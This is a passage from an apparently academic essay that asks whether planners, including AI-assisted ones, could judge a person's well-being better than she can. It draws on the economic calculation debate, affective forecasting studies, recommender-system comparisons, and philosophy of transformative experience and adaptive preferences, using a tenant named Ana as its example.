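| What the office lacks | Would a faster computer help? | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Time to work out the best match | Yes | No |
| News that Ana's neighbour is ill | Only in acting on it sooner | Yes, if it arrives in time |
| A reason Ana cannot put into words | Only with data to learn from | Yes, if her past choices show a pattern |
| A common scale for different tenants' good | No | Only after someone decides what to compare |
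| A preference Ana has not yet formed | No | Not until she has chosen |

Hayek himself drew this distinction in 1982, in a passage that Boettke and colleagues quote. He argued that economists may suppose that certain facts exist, but may not assume that some agency knows them unless they can show how it would learn them. Similarly, a best match between tenants and flats may exist even if the office has no way to find it.

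Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that artificial intelligence now supplies much of what planners lacked, both data and processing capacity. They model a firm with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the firm does better when they also own the cafés, because they then have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood wants. This is Hayek's conclusion in formal terms. If AI can turn that knowledge into something headquarters can own, the advantage may shift to the centre. A sufficient condition for central ownership to do better, with N similar managers, is

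λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, α is the share of that value she could achieve alone, and K is the number of cafés that headquarters can track. With 100 cafés and α at 0.5, λ has to exceed about 3.0 if headquarters can track 50 cafés, but only about 1.5 if it can track all of them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give real examples. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart's analysts can use sales data to learn of a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, which once only the local shopkeeper might have known. These cases count against any claim that local knowledge can never reach a centre. But both companies already aimed to make money, and they used the data to work out how. Walmart can discover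 that a customer will keep buying peppermint ice cream without knowing whether it is good for her. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that predictive models work less well for highly idiosyncratic preferences, though they expect such gaps to shrink.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, answers that the same technology could instead move knowledge away from the center. Much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains for instance, is at headquarters, and a café owner with a good AI system might no longer need headquarters. He also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. His first point also applies to Ana. A system that had learned from thousands of moves could advise her as easily as it could advise the housing office, and before deciding, she could add what only she knew.

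Boettke and Candela (2023), economists in Hayek's tradition, argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that more computing cannot replace the discovery that takes place through competition. Boettke and colleagues add that a computer cannot use tacit knowledge because such knowledge is by definition inarticulate. As stated, this argument fails, because a system can learn from examples what nobody has articulated. The model that Spangher and colleagues trained on readers' verdicts did this.

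Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines* (2026), make a better argument, close to Buchanan's. Prices result from buying and selling, so a planner who abolished the market would have no prices to feed into his computer. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* argues more specifically that only competitive bidding shows what people would give up for one use of a resource rather than another, and that models trained on non-market data lack this information. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reply that technical advances do affect whether socialist planning is feasible, and that the debate has already changed in response to them.

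Much of this dispute is about how to produce things rather than what people should want. Even Cottrell and Cockshott, who proposed in the 1990s that computers plan production using labour time, would leave consumers to choose their own ends. People would spend labour certificates on whatever goods they liked, so that planners could see what to make.

A planner concerned with well-being would also lose less without market prices than an industrial planner would. A bid for tin is good evidence of what the tin is worth to a manufacturer, who can check it against his accounts. A bid for a flat is weaker evidence of how good the flat would be for the bidder, since it depends on her income and on her guess about what living there would be like. To improve on that guess, the housing office would need to know how people like her had fared after moving.

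## How well people predict and report their own feelings

When Ana turns down the larger flat, she is predicting that she would feel worse across the city than she does on her own street. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. They test it by asking people how they will feel after some event, then asking them how they feel once it has happened. If the event is rare, they may instead compare forecasts by people who have not been through it with reports by people who have.

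In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) distinguish absolute from relative accuracy. If a woman who usually rates her pleasant feelings at 50 out of 100 forecasts 80 for the next day and then reports 60, her forecast was 20 points too high in absolute terms. In relative terms she was right, because she predicted a better day than usual and had one. Ana can choose between two flats if she knows which would make her feel better, but to decide how much extra rent to pay for the better one, she also needs to know how much better she would feel.

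### Tenure, break-ups and California

Much of the doubt about people's forecasts goes back to *Immune Neglect*, by Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998). One of their studies concerned tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse after some years of work. They wrote to assistant professors in the liberal arts college of the University of Texas at Austin and to everyone the college had considered for tenure over about ten years. Thirty-three assistant professors predicted how happy they would be if they received tenure and if they were refused it. Forty-seven people who had received tenure and 20 who had been refused it reported how happy they were. In another study, students did the same for the beginning and end of a romance. Everyone used a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

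| Situation | Average forecast | Average report | People reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Refused tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |
| Granted tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| Granted tenure, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 | 22 |
| Up to two months after a break-up | 3.89 | 5.42 | 36 |
| Up to six months into a relationship | 5.79 | 5.91 | 57 |

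People made their largest errors about bad events. The assistant professors knew they would recover from being denied tenure, but they expected it to take longer than it seems to have taken others. Gilbert and colleagues explain this by a "psychological immune system", the habits of excuse and reinterpretation that people use to make the best of a disappointment. People don't notice these habits, so they leave them out of their forecasts.

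The tenure result depends on seven people, and the standard error of their average is about 0.75 points. The groups may also have differed from the start. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the assistant professors who most dreaded a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one, leaving those who minded least to be refused. To avoid this problem, the researchers followed the same voters through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. They reached only 25 of the original 57 a month later, but the pattern was similar. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had predicted a happiness of 4.07 and reported 5.33. Although they had not expected to, they had also warmed to the winner, George Bush, before he took office.

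Schkade and Kahneman, in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), studied a question closer to Ana's. They recruited 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life, from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student with their own values and interests would be at one of the other universities. Adjusted for differences such as ethnicity, the California students' ratings of their own lives were only 0.01 points higher than the Midwestern students'. Students in the Midwest expected those in California to be 0.57 points more satisfied, and students in California expected a difference of 0.64.

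The students were right that Californians like their weather better, and the real gap in satisfaction with winter weather was about four points. But the students overestimated how much the weather affects a person's satisfaction with life as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, in which whatever a person attends to while making a judgement seems to matter more than it will in daily life. People think about the climate when they compare two regions, but mostly about other things when they live in one.

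No one in this study moved or forecast their own life, so it is weak evidence about how well Ana can predict hers. The students were more like the housing officer, because they were judging somebody else's life elsewhere. They also rated similar students elsewhere at 1.99 on average, while students rated themselves at 2.79, and this error was larger than the one about California. The officer could also fall for a focusing illusion, because the file contains floor space and rent, the differences between the flats that are easiest to see. Ana can make the same mistake about her street. These studies count against the belief that people are good judges of their future feelings, but they don't show that anyone else is better, because none of them compares a person's forecast with an outsider's forecast for that same person.

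### Whether the questions caused the errors

In the tenure study, the researchers asked one group how happy they would be in general after being refused tenure. They asked another group, whose tenure had already been decided, only how happy they were in general. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the two groups were answering different questions. Someone who has just imagined being refused may take "how happy will you be?" to mean "how happy will you be about that?"

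They tested this with 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Obama's supporters forecast almost the same happiness whether the question was about their feelings in general (7.43 on a nine-point scale) or about his victory (7.50). After the election, students asked about their feelings in general were less elated or less miserable than they had forecast, while those asked about the result felt much as they had expected. Forecasts correlated at 0.89 with reported feelings about the result, but at only 0.30 with reported feelings in general. The 0.89 correlation overstates how well the students forecast a little, since anyone who knew which candidate a student supported could have made a good guess at how the student would feel about the result.

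When the researchers asked another 200 students to imagine their candidate winning the next election, three quarters of those who got the general question said they had understood it to be about moments when the result came to mind. In a study of exam grades, two extra questions that made the distinction clear led students to expect less misery from a low grade, raising their average forecast from 4.33 to 5.14 out of nine.

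Levine and colleagues also combined 84 studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. They measured the gap between forecast and report in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. When researchers asked people after a delay how they felt in general, people had overestimated their feelings by 0.80. When researchers asked how they felt about the event itself, people had overestimated by 0.37 after a delay and not at all immediately after the event.

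Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine's group had left out contrary studies and misclassified others. They recalculated the figures for questions about the event as 0.53 and 0.50, in place of 0.37 and zero. Levine, Lench and colleagues defended their classification with a new experiment in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). People who read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, rating it 4.92 out of nine. Those who read the whole article reported 4.33 immediately afterwards, but only 2.93 after watching a neutral video for two minutes.

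Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their feelings in general. They disagree about how large the error is and whether people also misjudge their feelings about the event itself. Someone can predict her feelings about an event correctly and still overestimate its effect on her well-being. For example, Ana might move and feel four points worse whenever she thinks about her old street, exactly as she forecast. If she expected to think about it half the time, she forecast an average loss of two points. If she actually thinks about it a twentieth of the time, the average loss is 0.2 points. Gilbert and colleagues had already argued in 1998 that a person who forgets how rarely she will think about an event has made a real mistake, however the question is worded. That seems right for anyone deciding whether to move, though Ana would also lose conversations on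 the stairs that she enjoys without thinking about the street.

The literature may also exaggerate how badly people predict their feelings. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) reports that 66 per cent of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" and "failure" in their titles. Other studies have found that people predicted their feelings accurately or underestimated how strong they would be.

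### Forecasts and reports in ordinary life

Most decisions concern more ordinary things than elections. Moeck and colleagues had 209 adults rate their feelings from 0 to 100 up to nine times a day for a week, and forecast each evening how they would feel the next day. On average, people overestimated the next day's pleasant feelings by about 3 points and unpleasant feelings by about 6, compared with their ratings during the day. Forecasts for the whole week were worse, with people overestimating their average unpleasant feelings by 16 points.

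The daily forecasts were informative but too extreme. When someone forecast 10 points more pleasant feeling than usual, she felt about 2.6 points more. An outsider who knew this could make good use of her forecast by adjusting it toward her usual level. In a second study, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to each morning, and in the evening they rated how it had made them feel. They overestimated their unpleasant feelings by only 0.16 on a five-point scale. These results fit the earlier point that people can learn better from daily routines, where feedback comes quickly, than from large, rare decisions.

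The size of the error also depends on when people report how they felt. During the day, they rated their unpleasant feelings at 23.7 on average. Looking back in the evening, they put the day's average at 29.5, almost exactly what they had forecast. A researcher who used only the evening ratings would conclude that the forecasts were unbiased. For a hedonist, the ratings during the day are probably the better guide to well-being, since they record feelings as people have them. But people often choose based on what they remember, and Ana may dread moving partly because she remembers a move as worse than it was.

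People's judgements of their lives as a whole can change with the order of the questions they are asked. Schkade and Kahneman describe a study in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when it came second. If someone at the housing office asked tenants about damp and then about their happiness, damp might therefore appear to matter a great deal, partly because they had just been reminded of it.

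All of these studies measure accuracy by comparing a person's earlier statement with a later one. Researchers who treat the later statement as correct have to assume that people know how they feel at the time, which is a modest form of the access claim. If Haybron is right to doubt whether people know their present feelings, the measurements are in question as well as the forecasts, and the true errors could be larger or smaller than the published ones.

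### Asking someone who has been there

Someone who imagines an experience badly may better predict how she will feel by asking a person who has had it. Gilbert (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with 25 women about to go on five-minute speed dates. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, some of the women read the man's profile and saw his photograph, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman forecast her own enjoyment, then saw the information she had missed, went on the date and rated it. Forecasts based on another woman's report had half the error of those based on the profile and photograph.

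In the second experiment, 88 students expected a peer to classify their personality. Those who knew how another student had reacted to the worst of three classifications predicted their own reaction with 63 per cent smaller errors than those who had read descriptions of all three. Few people believe that using another person's reaction to predict their own works. Three quarters of the women on the speed dates thought that the profile would have helped them more.

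The experiments are small, and they compare two kinds of information rather than two judges, because every participant made her own forecast. The women with the profiles had almost no private knowledge, as they had never met the man. The speed-dating result may also be flawed, because every woman saw the other woman's rating before her date. Seeing it could have shifted her own rating towards it, which would make forecasts based on the other woman's rating look more accurate than they were. Researchers have found this effect when websites show people a predicted rating.

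Gilbert explains this by saying that people mostly like the same things. He told Harvard Magazine that if two people ranked all human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 per cent. *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), the article that quotes him, adds that the method fails where reactions vary widely. Its success therefore depends on how far the variation claim is true of the experience in question, and the arithmetic of the savings example applies again. If people's reactions have variance V, the average reaction of a large group predicts one person's reaction with an expected squared error of V, and a single stranger's reaction does so with an error of 2V. Either predicts her reaction better than her own forecast does if its expected squared error is smaller than her squared bias plus her error variance.

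If Ana's forecasts are 12 points too gloomy on a 100-point scale and have an error variance of 100, their expected squared error is 244. If tenants' reactions to the new district have a standard deviation of 15 points, their variance, V, is 225. One former neighbour's report then has an expected squared error of 450, so Ana should prefer her own forecast. The average of several hundred reports has an expected squared error of about 225, slightly lower than hers. The office can collect those reports more easily than Ana can, which gives a planner an advantage, but she would have it too if the office published them. If she learned that her forecasts were too gloomy, she could also correct them and reduce her expected squared error to 100.

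### Films people have not yet seen

Film websites use the same method on a much larger scale when they recommend a film to someone because similar people enjoyed it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared recommendation systems with people's own forecasts, which is the comparison needed to test the access claim. They present it as a contest between Hayek's dispersed knowledge and the wisdom of crowds. MovieLens had asked its members how they expected to rate films they said they had not seen. Chen and colleagues found 551 of these guesses, from 277 members, where the same member rated the film at least a day later. They compared each guess with the site's own prediction and with predictions from systems they had trained on up to 33 million ratings.

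| Who predicted | Correlation with the later rating | Share of variance explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| The best trained system | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Members correctly predicted which of two films they would prefer 72 per cent of the time, and the trained systems 64 to 67 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On old films with many ratings, the systems did as well as the members or better. Members had the clearest advantage in predicting how much they would like a particular film. A member might know that the trailer had bored her or that a trusted friend loved the film, neither of which appears in the ratings.

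This is better evidence for the access claim than the speed-dating experiment is against it, though it has limits. The 551 guesses are about 2 per cent of the 26,020 that members made, because most were never followed by a rating. People watch what they expect to like, and they may rate a film to match their guess. To check for this matching, the researchers used films that members had rated years earlier and then reported as unseen. The guesses could not have influenced these old ratings, and the correlation between the two was still 0.67, although some members may have half remembered the film. Film lovers also get far more practice than Ana, who has had a handful of moves, and they get a clear result after two hours.

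The members' knowledge was easy to transfer. When Chen and colleagues added the guesses to all the data the systems used, the share of variance they could explain rose from 0.34 to 0.51. A member could give what she had concluded from the trailer or the friend as a single number, without mentioning either. The main obstacle was that people ignored 98.8 per cent of the requests. The housing office could likewise ask Ana to rate the new flat out of ten and combine her answer with earlier tenants' reports.

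The access claim also covers "those close by", for whom the evidence is less favourable. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Yeomans and others in which a recommender system predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than the person's friends and family did. Jokes are a narrow test, and a sister who cannot predict what Ana will laugh at may still know how she copes with moving. But if family members had the kind of knowledge the claim attributes to them, they would have to predict better than a statistical method, and on this task they did not.

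### What happens when people give reasons

An office that asked Ana for a number would probably want her reasons too. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment that suggests giving reasons could make things worse. Students evaluated five posters and then chose one to take home. Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) gives the details. Two posters were of paintings, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises, and three were humorous, such as cats with captions. Half the students first explained why they liked or disliked each poster. The other half explained why they had chosen their degree, so that they too had given reasons for something.

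Students who had not given reasons for their taste in posters rated the posters of paintings at about 7 out of 9 and the humorous posters at about 4, and 95 per cent of them took a painting. Students who had given reasons were more likely to take a humorous poster, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the other students.

Wilson and colleagues think that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words and sound like plausible reasons. Students can easily say that a caption is funny, but find it hard to say what is pleasant about water lilies. If they then choose based on the reasons they found, they end up with something that suits them less well. The same could happen to Ana if she is asked to justify her refusal. She may find it easier to talk about rent and floor space than about her street, and so persuade herself to move.

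This is unusually direct evidence for the tacitness claim, because students were happier with their choices when they hadn't explained their preferences. It meets the requirement that evidence of tacit knowledge include success, and it fits Polanyi's view that people perform worse when they attend to what they normally rely on. But the stakes were low, and analysing their tastes may make people harder to please for some weeks, whatever they have chosen.

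The experiment gives the access claim much less support. Nearly all the students who were left to their feelings chose a painting, and the experimenters already knew that most students preferred paintings. The students' knowledge was tacit but hardly local, since an outsider who gave everyone the water lilies would have done well.

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports two related experiments with similar results. In one, 49 students tasted strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reactions agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. In the other, 243 students assessed college courses, and analysing their reasons again made them agree less with expert opinion. Agreement with experts is a poor measure of a person's own good, however, because a student may enjoy a jam that experts dislike. The poster experiment used a better measure, the students' own later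 satisfaction.

The interviewers who drew out what nurses knew about infections in newborn babies asked about particular cases the nurses had dealt with, while the psychologists asked students to explain a preference in general. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. Rating the posters apparently did no harm in itself, since the students who did not analyse their taste rated them too. A planner who wants to use tacit knowledge could therefore ask people for a verdict or an account of a particular day, and be careful about asking for a justification.

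### Predicting what one will do

How Ana would feel across the city depends partly on what she would do there. She may intend to take the bus back every Sunday to see her neighbours, and predict her happiness assuming she will. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews evidence that people are poor at predicting their own behaviour. They underestimate how long tasks will take, overestimate how often they will act generously, and expect to carry out plans that they later drop. They base these predictions on what they intend now and disregard how similar plans turned out before.

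Observers predict better than the person involved in some of this research. Observers given information about another person's task predicted later completion dates than that person did and paid more attention to past experience. People also predict other people's generosity fairly accurately while overestimating their own. An officer who knows that most tenants stop visiting their old street within three months would have good reason to discount Ana's plan. But outsiders can share a person's optimism. One paper found that people betting in online prediction markets overestimate how often others achieve their own goals. The officer therefore has an advantage only if someone recorded how earlier plans ended.

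To make a large decision, a person has to predict both what she will do in a new life and how it will feel. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023) examined several such decisions, including how medical students ranked the hospital programmes where they hoped to train. People said they relied more on how strongly they expected to feel than on how often or for how long, and they predicted strength more accurately than frequency or duration. The medical students who best predicted the strength of their feelings were also more satisfied with their programmes several months later.

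That is some evidence that people can forecast usefully even for very important decisions, but it is hard to tell what caused the satisfaction. If most students expected to be happy with their programme, those who turned out to be happy would score as accurate forecasters simply because things had gone well. Each student also experienced only one programme, so she could report whether she liked it but not whether she would have been happier at her second choice.

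## Goods a person cannot yet know and preferences shaped by hardship

Ana has never lived across the city, but she has lived in several flats and taken many buses, so she can roughly guess what the move would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people facing certain choices cannot make such a guess. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she describes a person whose friends have all become vampires. They love it and urge her to join them, but say a human cannot understand what it is like. Paul thinks people deciding whether to have a first child are in much the same position.

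### Becoming a parent

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. She borrows Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves the room. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what someone cares about most. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches a person something new but does not change her values. Having a child usually changes both what a person knows and what she values.

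*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) applies this to ordinary decision theory. To choose rationally, Ana would estimate how good each possible outcome would be for her, multiply each value by the outcome's probability, and take the option with the highest total. If she wants to decide whether to have a child by what it would be like for her, she has no value to put into the calculation, because she has never had a child and does not know what it is like. She cannot rationally choose to stay childless on this basis either, because she would have to compare that life with one she cannot assess. A cautious rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does not help, because she would still need to know how bad the worst outcome is.

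Paul's conclusion applies only to choices people base on what the experience would be like. A farmer who wants more help with the harvest can rationally decide to have children, whatever parenthood feels like.

### What parents can tell other people

The obvious reply is that Ana can ask people who have children. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, defend this reply with the example of a Mystery Closet at a funfair, which gives customers an experience that almost none of them has had before. Thousands have tried it, and all of them greatly valued it. Mary hasn't been inside and has no idea what the experience is like, but she has excellent evidence that it would be good for her. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know enough to avoid it. Elizabeth Harman argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) that a woman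 can rely on testimony in this way when deciding whether to become a mother, even if she cannot imagine motherhood.

This reply separates what parenthood is like from how good or bad parents find it. What it is like may be the best example so far of knowledge that nobody can put into words, at least for someone who has not had the experience. But parents can easily report how good or bad they found it, and a planner would mainly need those reports. The tacitness claim can therefore be true of what an experience is like even if the transfer claim is false of how good it is.

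Parents, unlike the customers at the funfair, do not all agree. Paul found the research mixed in 2015. Many studies reported that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives on average, while one reported that fathers were more satisfied and mothers were not. Such comparisons are a weak guide for Ana, because the parents may have differed from childless people before they had children. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, adds that people can choose only to try for a child. Many who try never have one, and many who do not want a child have one anyway. A study meant to guide the choice should therefore compare people who try with people who do not, whether or not they go on to have children.

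Even a good average might not apply to Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry gives an example based on Sarah Moss's work. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural do. A woman who has not decided about the epidural does not know that her chance is one half. She may also belong to another unusual group that nobody has identified. Paul allows that research might one day show which characteristics make people better off as parents, though she suspects this would help only up to a point. Better data would therefore weaken this part of her answer.

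Paul also finds it bizarre to follow statistics over one's own feelings. She imagines Anne, who has always expected motherhood to make her miserable but has a child because statistics show that it would maximize her well-being. This example counts against relying on statistics less than it seems to, because by Paul's own argument Anne cannot know what motherhood would be like, so her expectation of misery is poor evidence about it. If a person's good depends on what she wants, Anne's aversion may still matter as a desire rather than as a forecast.

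Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, gives a stronger answer. Even if everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy is content afterwards, that is no reason for Ana to have one, because the operation changed the standards by which they judge. People who are happy to have become vampires or parents may have changed in the same way. Parents can tell Ana how people value parenthood after it has changed them, but she still has to decide how much that should count for her now.

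An invented example shows how much depends on this decision. By her present values, Ana rates her childless life at 7 out of 10 and would go on doing so. By the same values, she rates a life organized around a child at 4, because it would leave little room for the things she cares about now. If she became a parent, she would come to rate that life at 9. Let w be the weight that her present values get, and 1 − w the weight of the values she would have later. The value of parenthood is then

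4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

This is more than 7 when w is below 0.4. If four fifths of women like Ana came to rate parenthood at 9 and the rest at 3, their average would be 7.8, and w would have to be below about 0.21. A survey could supply the ratings and the proportions, but not w, because w is a judgement about which of Ana's values should count. Richard Pettigrew has proposed combining a person's past, present and future values in a weighted sum of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that his method also assumes Ana's ratings now can be compared with her ratings as a parent, which philosophers still dispute.

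Paul proposes that Ana ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. If she prefers to remain as she is, Paul thinks other people have no business telling her that she has failed to see what is best for her, even if she would have been happier as a parent. This protects Ana's right to choose without assuming that she is the best judge of how the choice would turn out.

### What a fully informed person would want

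Some desire theorists hold that a person's good depends on what she would want if she were fully informed. These full-information accounts seem to avoid the problem of ignorance. In Peter Railton's version, a person's good is what her fully informed self would want her actual, uninformed self to want. This matters because the actual Ana might need a guidebook to the new district that a fully informed Ana would have no use for.

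Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's outline of his argument, posted on the forum LessWrong, sets out the ways the informed adviser might learn about each possible life. If she knows the lives only from descriptions, she is like Mary in the black-and-white room. She could live them one after another and remember them all. But if she had raised a child in one life, she could not then live as a woman who had never had a child, because she would remember the child and probably miss it. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would live each one as it really is, but her values would differ from life to life, and somebody would have to combine her verdicts.

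Mill's competent judges, who have tried both of the pleasures they compare, have a milder form of this problem. A former monk who becomes a gardener may know gardening quite differently from someone who has always gardened, because he once lived in a monastery.

Gwern replies that the argument requires the adviser never to make a mistake, which is too much to ask. Mark Murphy suggests that a theory requiring less than full information might avoid the objection. This seems right for choices that don't change a person's values. Ana could spend a month in each flat, remember both and compare them well enough. The objection is much stronger when each life would give her different values, as with parenthood or the monastery. A commenter on Gwern's outline proposes that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, neither life is better for her. This answer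 is coherent, but it doesn't help her choose.

An ideal planner would have the same trouble. Suppose a computer could simulate every life open to Ana and record how she would rate each one as she lived it. It would have far more information than Ana ever could, but the ratings would come from different versions of her. To rank the lives, the computer would need a value for w, which no further simulation could provide. Its designers would have to choose the value or leave the choice to Ana as she is now. A planner who accepted hedonism could avoid this problem by adding up the pleasure in each life, regardless of which version of Ana preferred it.

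David Enoch, whom another commenter quotes, asks why anyone should idealize desires. People make sure a watch has a good battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If Ana's good consisted in what she wanted, there would be no similar reason to correct her desires. Correcting them makes more sense if they are evidence about a good that does not depend on them. But then a planner could look for other evidence too, and Ana's informed wishes would lose some of their special authority.

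### Working towards a value

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often work their way into new values, whereas Paul's main example makes a transformation look like a single step. In a review of the book, also titled *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that people who are thinking of having children imagine it, read about it, and watch or play with other people's children. They do this on and off, and the decision to go ahead is one step in a longer process.

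Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration. In an example from Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved by a new theory*, someone who has never had much interest in classical music decides to learn to appreciate it. She cannot yet hear what makes it worth the trouble, so her reason for trying is hard to state. Callard calls it a proleptic reason, a provisional one that points to a good she only partly grasps. She may begin with something that already appeals to her, such as a friend's company, and expect to find better reasons later. Callard thinks this explains more than a wish only to discover a new self, which would give her no reason to choose music over any other unfamiliar experience.

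Suppose that Ana joins a choir and finds Bach dull for the first year. A system that recommends music based on what she has enjoyed would suggest less Bach. It might correctly predict what she would enjoy that week and still work against what she is trying to do. But she could tell it that she wants to learn to like Bach, so this knowledge is not tacit. The choirmaster, who has taught many beginners, probably knows more than she does about what she will come to hear in the music. Aspiration therefore gives a planner a reason not to rely on past choices alone, but it does little to support the access claim. Ana's own experience becomes important later, when she finds out whether Bach has become valuable to her. Unlike a chooser on Buchanan's view, who forms a preference by choosing, she is aiming at something she may fail to reach.

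### Coming to want less

People who have had little may come to want little. A preference formed by adjusting to poor options is called an adaptive preference. Jon Elster wrote about such preferences in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have also written about them. They developed the capability approach, which assesses how people are faring by what they are able to do and be. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* reports that adaptation is a common reason for refusing to equate well-being with happiness. Adaptation is also a problem for desire theories, and for the capability approach when it relies on people's desires.

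If Ana has asked for repairs for years and then given up, she may tell the office that the damp no longer bothers her, and she may mean it. An official who trusted her rating would put her flat at the bottom of the repair list, even though the damp is still harming her lungs.

In a 2011 book mainly about poor and oppressed women in the global South, Serene Khader argues that public institutions should act when preferences of this kind keep people from flourishing. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes her method as deliberative perfectionism. Institutions using it start from an idea of what a flourishing life includes, but they deliberate with the people affected over what to change. Under this approach, people can be wrong about their own good, but what they know is still essential.

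Outsiders can easily mistake a shortage of options for an adaptive preference. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a woman who cannot feed her daughter and decides to marry a man with a steady income because she sees that her daughter will not survive otherwise. Writers who follow Khader's classification count such forced trade-offs as one kind of adaptive preference. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* rejects this and reserves the term for preferences caused by a person's psychological traits. The narrower use seems better, because the woman has not come to think that food is unimportant or that she deserves no better marriage. She has judged her situation well, and an official who tried to correct her values would not give her the food or income she needs.

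Two questions help separate these cases. Does the person know the alternative, preferably from having tried it? Would she take it if she could keep everything else she cares about?

| Case | Does she or he know the alternative? | Would she or he take it at no other cost? | What the acceptance probably shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman who marries to feed her daughter | Yes | Yes, she would take the food without the marriage | A sound choice among bad options |
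| Ana, who no longer minds the damp | Barely, after so many years | She says she would not bother | Adjustment to deprivation, if she changes her mind in a dry flat |
| The monk who has known only the monastery | No | Nobody can tell yet | Very little |
| Ana, who turns down the larger flat after a month there | Yes | No | Informed acceptance |

The housing office could check its conclusion by asking people who have moved in each direction. Suppose 94 of 100 tenants who moved from damp flats to dry ones would refuse to go back, and 90 of 100 who moved from dry flats to damp ones want to return. The office could then reasonably conclude that contented tenants in damp flats have adjusted to something bad. If most people in both groups instead preferred wherever they had ended up, the office would learn that people adapt to either kind of flat, but not which kind is better. Parenthood may be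 more like this second case, with both parents and childless people glad to be as they are.

The office can act without being certain. If it offers to repair the damp for free, tenants who have adjusted to it can find out what they were missing, and tenants who really do not mind can refuse.

### Disability

A deaf man who has built his life around a Deaf community is considering a cochlear implant, a device that would let him perceive sound. He says that his life is good and that he does not want to hear. If we discount this as an adaptive preference because he has never known hearing, we would also have to discount a hearing person's dread of deafness. She has never known deafness, and she formed her preference by growing up with the only life open to her.

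Her judgement may also be distorted in a predictable way. The students who overestimated how much the weather adds to a Californian's happiness were thinking about the weather when they answered. A hearing person who imagines being deaf will think about silence rather than the work, friends and meals that would fill most of her day. Outsiders can also overlook the disadvantages of a cure. Paul describes a man, blind from birth, who gets around well and is considering an operation that would let him see. The skills he has developed over a lifetime would not transfer easily to a sighted life, so he might get around less well afterwards, and his relationships with his wife and children would change.

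The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that being deaf rather than hearing is a "mere-difference", which does not by itself make a life worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also points out that society offers disabled people the role of the brave inspiration, but no familiar picture of someone thriving in an unconventional body. Someone who hears a disabled woman call her life good may therefore mistake an accurate report for bravery and discount it. Paul doubts that outsiders can imagine what such lives are like, and concludes that they should trust this testimony more than they otherwise would.

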